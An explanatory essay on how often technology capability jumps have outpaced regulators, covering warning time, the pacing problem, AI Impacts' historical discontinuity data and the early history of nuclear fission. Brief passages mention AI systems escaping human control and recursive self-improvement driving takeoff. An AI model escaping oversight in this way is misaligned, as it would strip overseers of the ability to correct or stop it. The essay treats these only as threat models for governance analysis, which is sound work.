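# How often capability jumps have arrived too fast for institutions to react

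## Jumps, response lags and warning time

A capability jump is a gain in what a technology can do that comes much sooner than its past trend implied. For example, engineers might make a material a few percent stronger every year for decades, then use one new process to reach a strength that would have taken another century at the old rate. Researchers usually measure a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and call a jump measured this way a discontinuity. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments, regulators and treaty bodies move much more slowly than the technology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

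Researchers have counted jumps in the history of technology, but these counts don't show how many came too fast for institutions to react, because that depends on how long the necessary response takes. A year's notice is plenty if the response takes a month, but ten years may be too few if it requires a treaty.

### A timeline for the technology and the institution

A hypothetical example shows what has to be timed. Suppose the range of cheap cargo drones doubles every year, and smugglers need a range of 200 kilometres to fly goods across a strait. In year 0, the best of these drones can fly 25 kilometres. An engineer publishes the trend and points out that, if it continues, drones will be able to make the crossing.

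| Moment | Side | What happens | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible signal | Technology | Someone shows, on good evidence, that the capability is coming | 0 |
| Recognition | Institution | The responsible body accepts that it has to deal with the matter | 2 |
| Demonstration | Technology | The capability works for the first time | 3 |
| Wide availability | Technology | Many people or organisations can get it | 4 |
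| Harm or irreversible change | Technology | Serious damage, or a change nobody can undo, becomes possible | 4 |
| Decision | Institution | Lawmakers or officials adopt a measure | 5 |
| Rule in force | Institution | The measure binds | 7 |

*Warning time* runs from the first credible signal to the point where serious harm or irreversible change becomes possible. *Response lag* runs from the first demonstration to a binding measure in force. For the drones, both are four years, with the response lag running from year 3 to year 7. Because the two measures start at different moments, they have to be counted from the same signal before they can be compared. Counted from the engineer's publication, the warning time was four years and the response took seven, so the lawmakers were three years late.

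Drone range followed its old trend exactly, with no jump. The law still came too late because range was increasing faster than lawmakers responded.

If a new cable alloy let engineers build a bridge with a span that would have taken 150 years to reach on the old trend, that would be an enormous jump. But every bridge needs a permit, and an inspector has to approve the design before anyone drives across. These rules already deal with the danger, so no new response is needed, yet a count of jumps would include the bridge and leave out the drones.

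Jumps still matter because they can remove the early signal. When a capability improves smoothly, anyone who plots the trend can raise the alarm years ahead, as the engineer did when the range was 25 kilometres. If the range had jumped from 25 to 200 kilometres in a single season, with no theory to predict it, the signal would have arrived at the same time as the demonstration, and the warning time would have fallen from four years to one.

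"Credible" is the least precise word in these definitions. A minister has little to act on when half the experts dispute a forecast, and two historians could date the first credible signal of the same invention years apart. One remedy is to agree on the signals beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

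The same study distinguishes between a capability existing, being deployed and transforming society, and the gaps between these stages can be long. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are outdated because AI has advanced quickly since the survey. Question wording could also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is too little to explain a 69-year gap. The respondents evidently thought that building such machines was very different from transforming the economy.

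In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a concept similar to warning time. The first system to reach a given level of ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls steeply, and often within a couple of years a high-end gaming chip in a laptop is enough. Toner calls the period between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or to help power companies rework their security. Better forecasts and delayed release both lengthen the buffer. The concept suits misuse by hackers or terrorists, who have to wait until the technology is cheap. It suits other dangers less well, and Toner explicitly excludes AI systems that escape human control. Such systems could cause harm long before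 the capability is widely available, so warning time ends when harm becomes possible, regardless of who has the technology by then.

Much of an institution's delay can come before drafting begins. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots and other machines that run on general AI models, divides the delay into three parts. It proposes measuring observational lag by how late reports arrive, institutional lag by how long institutions take to respond, and distributive lag by how long it takes to adjust the distribution of gains and losses. The drone case had two years of observational lag. The article's argument is forward-looking, and it acknowledges that direct evidence of such machines in use is still limited.

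### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the general mismatch the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Part of the problem is procedural, because agencies have to consult, analyse costs and survive challenges in court. In 2001 the US appeals judges in the Microsoft antitrust case were weighing conduct about six years old, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Drafting also contributes, since a statute that describes the technology of its day can go out of date while it stays in force.

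*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, compares the typical interval between consequential AI changes reaching deployment with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. If the interval is shorter than the response time, there may be a timing mismatch, but safeguards may still be adequate. Restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a system back until further controls are ready. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between capability and control is growing, because one large change may use up a wide safety margin that ten small changes a year would leave intact.

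In a 1980 book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that faster lawmaking would not solve. While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", because firms have invested, users have changed their habits, and whole constituencies have come to depend on the technology as it is. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as making this worse, because slow institutions use up the period in which change is still easy. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society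 exposed.

Collingridge had little hope for better prediction and advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. These tend to have low fixed costs and use many small units rather than a few large ones. Collingridge considered long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure bad signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Following this advice shortens the response time and delays irreversible change. Genus and Stirling report that some readers think Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, and that the theory never settled who counts as an affected party or how such people would gain a real say.

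*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines several decades of mostly environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but far from disabling. New technology often carries familiar risks. A factory with a new design, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators need not wait to learn what the harm will be. In civil aviation and nuclear power, rare accidents are poorly understood, but control is strong because a few competent organisations run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The hard cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as refrigerants destroying the ozone layer, or loosely defined bundles of capabilities, a category in which the article includes AI.

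This is good evidence against fatalism, but even in the successful cases regulation usually came late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. In the article, such catching up counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss occurs in the meantime. That condition matters a great deal for warning time, because a late rule can still limit reversible harm after some damage has accumulated, but it may do nothing about harm that is irreversible.

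### What existing law already covers

Some legal scholars object to the metaphor of a race between law and technology. Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* that it treats the two as objects at measurable stages of progress, and that nobody had explained why that made sense. Many inventions require no legal change, such as the electric can opener, which saves time compared with the manual kind. The inventions that do cause legal problems let people do something new. In vitro fertilisation, for instance, made it possible to create an embryo outside the body, which existing rules about parents and children did not account for.

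Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of legal problem that new technology can create. A technology may need a special law that bans, limits or encourages it. It may be unclear how existing law applies. A rule may cover too much or too little because it was written without the new practice in mind. Or the premise behind a rule may no longer hold. These problems take very different amounts of time to fix, and only some of them need a legislature. A court can settle an uncertainty in one judgment, and an agency can often revise its own rule. A long wait for a statute therefore doesn't prove that the needed response was late, since the problem may not have required a statute.

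AI companies, too, are already subject to laws that predate them. Bengio and colleagues list tort law (which lets injured people claim compensation), criminal law and contract law. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which questioned specialists on European AI policy over several rounds, granted that regulation lags behind innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true". The expert argued that regulation sets out what society expects and that new technologies have to fit in with it.

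The reply is strong for ordinary harms and weaker for extreme ones. Damage done by an AI system is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application and whoever deployed it. Compensation also comes after the damage. The prospect of paying may make a company careful, but it does little about losses too large for any company to pay.

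### AI training, testing and takeoff

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following instructions written by hand. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be based on whether the output is correct.

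Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This has already caused a small pacing problem. Under some rules, the amount of computing power used in training determines which models need risk management. Such a threshold may miss a model that gets much of its ability from computation during use.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score and compare models. Most of the trend lines used to identify jumps in AI capability come from benchmark scores, so the weaknesses of benchmarks matter. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data. And a high score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work outside the test, so some benchmark results demonstrate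 a dangerous capability while others are only an early signal of one.

The largest jump that people discuss in AI is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Takeoff is abrupt if it takes months or less, and gradual if it takes years. If AI systems can do AI research, each better system may speed up work on the next, and this feedback loop could drive takeoff. Bengio and colleagues think that before 2030, progress could plausibly slow down, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically in this way.

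The earliest evidence of a takeoff would probably appear inside the companies that build the models. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to track it, but expect competition and fear of regulation to make the laboratories reluctant to share their findings. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind quickly changing capabilities. According to the paper, how well society can protect itself depends on how much time passes between a laboratory telling governments about a catastrophic capability and that capability spreading to malicious or irresponsible actors. Governments lose warning time without knowing it while a company keeps such a capability secret.

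## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in capability to learn whether they are common enough that people should expect one in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

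### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers first gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. Some came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora, others from a bounty on the AI Impacts website, and others from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). For each area they took up, they chose something they could measure and find old figures for, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

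To work out how fast the measure had been improving at each new data point, a researcher looked at the record so far and judged whether progress had been linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). If the pace had clearly changed, the researcher used only the period since the change. The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period.

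The size of the jump follows from one division:

years ahead = (new value − expected value) ÷ past gain per year

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The expected value today is 610. If the new record is 800, it exceeds the trend by 190 units, a jump equal to 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For an exponential trend, the researchers do the same calculation with logarithms, so that every doubling counts as an equal step.

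AI Impacts records any jump of at least ten years and calls it large if it reaches a hundred. A researcher then judges whether the jump is also robust, meaning that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. If the earlier data are noisy or thin, even a jump of several centuries may not count as robust.

The expected value keeps rising during years without progress. If a technology stands still for a century and then catches up to its trend in a day, the method therefore records no jump, even though the change would astonish officials who had watched the technology stand still.

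Explosives are one example of a technology that jumped ahead of its trend. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives rounded figures showing that the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945.

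If the trend is exponential, the rise from 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 more doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old pace. If the trend is linear, the earlier gain was 1.5 points per thousand years, so the next 4,498 points would have taken about three million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the trend as exponential and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Rounding is enough to explain the difference from 5,600. If relative effectiveness was 0.5 in the year 800 and 1.8 by 1942, the same calculation gives almost exactly 7,000. The other trends AI Impacts tried all gave more than 3,000 years, so the exact number means little, but the jump is enormous on every trend.

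### Ten large jumps

Ten events produced a large, robust jump. Several did so in more than one trend, but the table gives one figure per event.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
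| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Relative effectiveness of explosives | About 7,000 |
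| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

These ten come from a much longer list. AI Impacts measured 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust. The robustness test was strict enough to exclude Switzerland's Great Suspension Bridge of 1834. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts that bridge 403 years ahead of the trend, three times the figure for the George Washington Bridge, which passed the test.

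Grace counts only the George Washington Bridge as clearly ahead of the trend in record spans. The older bridge, at Fribourg in Switzerland, does not qualify because earlier records had grown too unevenly for its span to stand out clearly.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. These cases are not all independent, since the pyramid counts in three height trends and the *Great Eastern* in two ship-size trends. Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

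### The yearly rate and the share of progress

AI Impacts also calculated that, on average, a trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps per year, or one in a thousand years, but made about 14% of its progress in such jumps.

Jumps can be rare and still account for a sizable share of a technology's progress. For example, a measure might climb from 0 to 100 over a thousand years, gaining 14 points in a single year and the other 86 gradually. A year picked at random would have a one in a thousand chance of being the year of the jump, but a level picked at random between 0 and 100 would have a 14% chance of being passed during that year.

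An agency planning for a fixed period can use the yearly rate. At 0.001 a year, one trend has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump within ten years, so an agency responsible for a hundred unrelated trends should expect about one such jump per decade. The modern rate may well be higher, since nine of the ten events happened after 1850 and the average includes long stretches of early history with poor data.

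The share of progress that came in jumps is a suitable measure when a technology becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability and will reach that level sooner or later. The year it does so hardly matters then compared with whether it gets there gradually or in a jump, and the 14% figure gives a rough chance of a jump. In explosives, for example, a single jump crossed every threshold between 2 and 4,500 times the power of TNT.

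This use of the figure assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere along the path. If the threshold's order of magnitude is unknown, the share of logarithmic progress, 16%, is a better guide. The average also combines trends with at least one large robust jump, where such jumps accounted for 38% of progress, and 26 trends with none.

### Problems with the count

AI Impacts sought out trends that seemed to contain jumps, so the 32% figure is not an estimate for technology in general. The group calls its results a loose upper bound. However, some trends cover only a short period, and the researchers may have missed jumps outside it.

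The data are also poor in places, and many come from Wikipedia lists. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the researchers suspect they don't know about the gins in between. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

Park and Magee (2016) argue in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance, because in a fast-moving field many unrecorded improvements may lie between two recorded ones. This is a good reason to doubt the apparent jump in cotton gins. It gives little reason to doubt the jump in nuclear weapons, since AI Impacts checked that no earlier explosive beat the best chemical one, and an unrecorded bomb with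 a power between TNT and plutonium seems unlikely.

How far a technology appears to have jumped ahead of its trend can depend even more on the choice of curve than on the data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general. If ship size grew linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

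The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have been a terrible forecast. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Measuring length instead of weight also shrinks the jump. *Discontinuous Progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, does this and finds a jump of about 40 years.

Other jumps depend just as heavily on the measure. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the 2,085-year jump exists only for shorter ones. Early nuclear weapons show no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. This comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional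 bomb.

For institutions, the right measure of a jump is the one that determines the harm. A city's safety in 1945 depended on how much explosive power a single aircraft could carry, and the atomic bomb was a real jump by that measure. Many other jumps were in measures that few people had reason to care about. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more in trends for single product features, such as ship size, compared with 0.7 in all other trends. None of the six trends that were closer to a product's main purpose had a large jump.

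### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with fifty technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere researched each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the list, seemed big.

"Big" here is a looser standard than "large and robust". Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' test, which leaves four technologies, or 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven as large and robust. That is slightly more than a third, though seven is too small a sample to prove much. The two surveys suggest that choosing trends prone to jumps inflated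 AI Impacts' 32% by a factor of three or four.

Sempere also estimated a yearly rate of big jumps. Among technologies that had one, the first came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology's beginnings, whichever was later, which implies a rate of roughly 1% a year. If only about a tenth of technologies ever have a large robust jump, the rate for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year, which matches AI Impacts' figure. The match is partly coincidence, because Sempere counted only from the Industrial Revolution onward, while some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years.

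The AI Impacts researcher was also concerned that Sempere's list mixed broad entries, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so at least one of them is likely to have jumped. Sempere sorted the list by breadth and found the same share of big jumps, 24%, among the broad and narrow entries.

Another reader thought the exercise close to useless because, with enough hindsight and archives, almost any development looks continuous on some graph. This reader thought it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to make decisions about it, such as whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey had not explained jumps away like this. For instance, it counted radar as a jump even though radar went through several versions during the Second World War.

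When a technology jumps ahead of its trend, even careful observers lose the early warning that the trend would have given them. Steady progress can also surprise people who weren't following it.

### What tends to follow a jump

Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. The relative effectiveness of explosives had once taken about 500 years to double, but after 1945 it doubled roughly every 18 months.

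If this pattern is general, an institution that has just been surprised should expect further rapid progress and plan its response around the new pace. But Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It is also partly a product of the method, since the first point on a much steeper trend will usually lie far above the old one. Some jumps were not followed by rapid progress. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

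*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides independent evidence that advances cluster. Yin and Wang analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and AI. In every field, records came in bursts with long lulls between them, and the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Progress was somewhat predictable in the short run but very unpredictable in the long run. Yin and Wang counted attempts instead of years and included records of any size, so their results don't show how often large jumps occur.

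Two of AI Impacts' own trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a point in 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. The neural network AlexNet's famous 2012 advance in image recognition was only a few years ahead of the previous rate, though that comparison rests on just two years of earlier competition results.

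Two trends are very little evidence about AI, and both end before the current generation of systems. AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off also leaves out smaller jumps that can matter to institutions. Where progress is fast, a jump of four years at the old rate can be a very large gain in ability, and it would strongly affect an institution that needs five years to respond.

### Evidence from forecasting errors

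Another way to estimate a base rate is to measure how far technology forecasts have missed. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper, including transistors, solar modules, beer and many industrial chemicals. They then forecast costs up to twenty years ahead from various past dates, extrapolating from the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

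Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Because the shocks never wash out, they accumulate, and forecasts get worse with distance. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the average squared error should grow roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the drift. The real errors grew in this way, but they were larger than in the simplest version of the model because shocks in neighbouring years tended to be similar. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme shocks that occur much more often than they would under a bell curve. Trend breaks happened, but were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts.

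Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly deviations from their trend. According to the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted, a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year typically deviates from its trend by almost 10% in a year, or about one year of progress. Ten years of progress in a single year would be a deviation about ten times the typical size, which would almost never happen if deviations followed a bell curve.

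Farmer and Lafond's 53 series contain too little data to contradict AI Impacts. They add up to about 1,000 years of observations, so at AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 a year they should contain about one large robust jump, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Farmer and Lafond also selected for steady improvement, and they measured cost, a measure on which even nuclear weapons made no obvious jump.

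Average costs can also hide sudden improvements in the best products. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components and tracked the top 1% on each measure. Across 204 measures, the leading products improved by more than about 26% in roughly one year out of nine. In a closer look at 29 measures, 78% of these spurts ended within a year. These gains are tiny compared with those on AI Impacts' list, but they suggest that it is quite common for the best products to stall and then improve suddenly.

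Adding more data has done little to make such jumps predictable. M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty indicators of competition and product variety to a forecast based on past progress alone, and the forecast got worse. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares simple time trends with Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production. The two give similar predictions when production grows at a fairly steady rate.

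Even without a jump, a technology can end up far ahead of schedule. Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, but gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The model's forecast errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies a 5% chance that the price would fall by 2030 to the level the trend predicted for 2047, or lower. A lead like that builds up gradually, and anyone who repeats the forecast every year can see it growing.

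*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement and statistical models for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts tended slightly towards predicting faster reductions than occurred at horizons beyond eleven years, so past errors offer no simple rule for correcting the next forecast.

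## What causes jumps, and which could be foreseen

Extending a trend can't predict a jump, but an observer who knows what causes jumps can sometimes do better by watching something other than the trend. Of the ten large jumps that AI Impacts found, some happened when a technology became good enough for a use that had been out of reach, some relied on a newly discovered physical effect, and some came from unusual spending, ambition or demand.

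### Crossing a threshold

Aircraft improved steadily from 1903, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, because no plane could fly far enough. A nonstop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first planes flew only hundreds of feet. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because sixteen years of gradual gains in aircraft speed entered the record at once.

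The 1919 jump in transatlantic speed could have been foreseen from the trend in aircraft speed and range, but not from earlier transatlantic speeds, because until then only ships had made the crossing. Newspaper readers could also have expected it, since the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first flight across and several teams were preparing to try.

The first intercontinental ballistic missile also had to cross a threshold of distance, and simple physics shows why the jump in speed was so large. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so the distance it covers depends on how fast it is going when its engines cut out. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance is

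distance = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, a missile needs a speed of nearly 9,800 knots, which gives it a forward speed of about 6,900. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, was the 288 knots of a 1945 airliner. The first missile to make the crossing therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast. One slow enough to be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend would have come down within 300 kilometres.

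More than a decade before the first intercontinental missile, an observer could have estimated fairly accurately how large the jump in rocket capability would be. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached an altitude of about 174 kilometres. A rocket that can climb to a given height can travel about twice that distance over the ground, so rockets already had a potential range of some 350 kilometres. To cross the Atlantic, they needed to become a little under three times as fast. The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, a date that an observer charting rocket speeds might have missed by several years.

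Rockets caused a jump only because their speed was rising faster than that of aircraft. Grace points out that if the two had improved together, aircraft would have been nearly as fast as missiles by the time missiles could cross the ocean.

The Atlantic telegraph is a similar case. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. Once a cable spanned the ocean, the speed of short messages no longer depended on the speed of ships.

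### New physical effects

Before 1945 every explosive got its energy from chemical reactions. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram, and Grace notes that there are no alternatives in between. The first weapon to use nuclear energy efficiently was therefore going to be far stronger than any chemical explosive.

Grace finds that critical mass, the amount of nuclear material below which a chain reaction dies out, explains very little of the jump, though people often cite it as the cause. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until scientists discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in 1938. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate. Grace also sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the jump in explosives. Some writers compare AI that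 suddenly starts to improve itself to a critical mass, but in Grace's view that analogy concerns how fast a reaction runs inside one bomb.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which they work jumped after theory had suggested it wouldn't. The first superconductor, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, and the record rose slowly from there. Physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Matthias's *The search for high temperature superconductors*, written when the record was 21 kelvin, discussed raising it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, to between 25 and 32 kelvin.

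In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and a year later a related ceramic did so above 90. The 1986 material was close to the temperature trend, but its composition was a surprise. The discovery gave specialists about a year's notice that a class of untested materials might break the supposed temperature limit. The record had passed 130 kelvin by 1993, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

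Discoveries in basic science don't usually have such effects. Using a list of discoveries, Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 of comparable importance, and thinks that far fewer immediately brought a new capability. The eight trends most closely related to basic physics weren't especially prone to jumps either.

### What people knew about fission from 1933 to 1945

People had more warning of nuclear weapons than of the new superconductors, though some had more than others. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, after reading that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had criticised the idea of atomic power. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike more atoms, and the reaction would multiply. According to the Nuclear Museum, an H. G. Wells novel describing atomic explosions had already interested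 Szilard in the subject.

Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and tried to give it to the British government so that it would stay secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned it down in October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted it the following February. The War Office's refusal was reasonable, because Szilard did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and the patent relied partly on particles that nobody had shown to exist. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard himself wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, because he thought the process would not work.

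That same month the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested the correct explanation in 1934, but offered no proof and had little influence. Fission gave Szilard's idea of a chain reaction the physical process it had lacked. Within about a week of one another, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw that a chain reaction might be possible.

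Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany, but Fermi called it a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed in one afternoon that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists were still arguing about whether to publish when Joliot-Curie's group reported the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Columbia's head of physics then decided to publish everything, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that their results had leaked.

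On 22 April 1939 Joliot-Curie's group published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject the same day. Late April is therefore a reasonable date for the first credible public signal, more than six years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

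The published evidence then became misleading. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that a chain reaction needed 44 tons of uranium-235, the rare form used in bombs, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back. Thirteen tons is about 200 times the amount of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two would be enough. That was too low, but it made a bomb look practical. They reported it to the British government in a secret memorandum, so anyone relying on published work was left with Perrin's figure.

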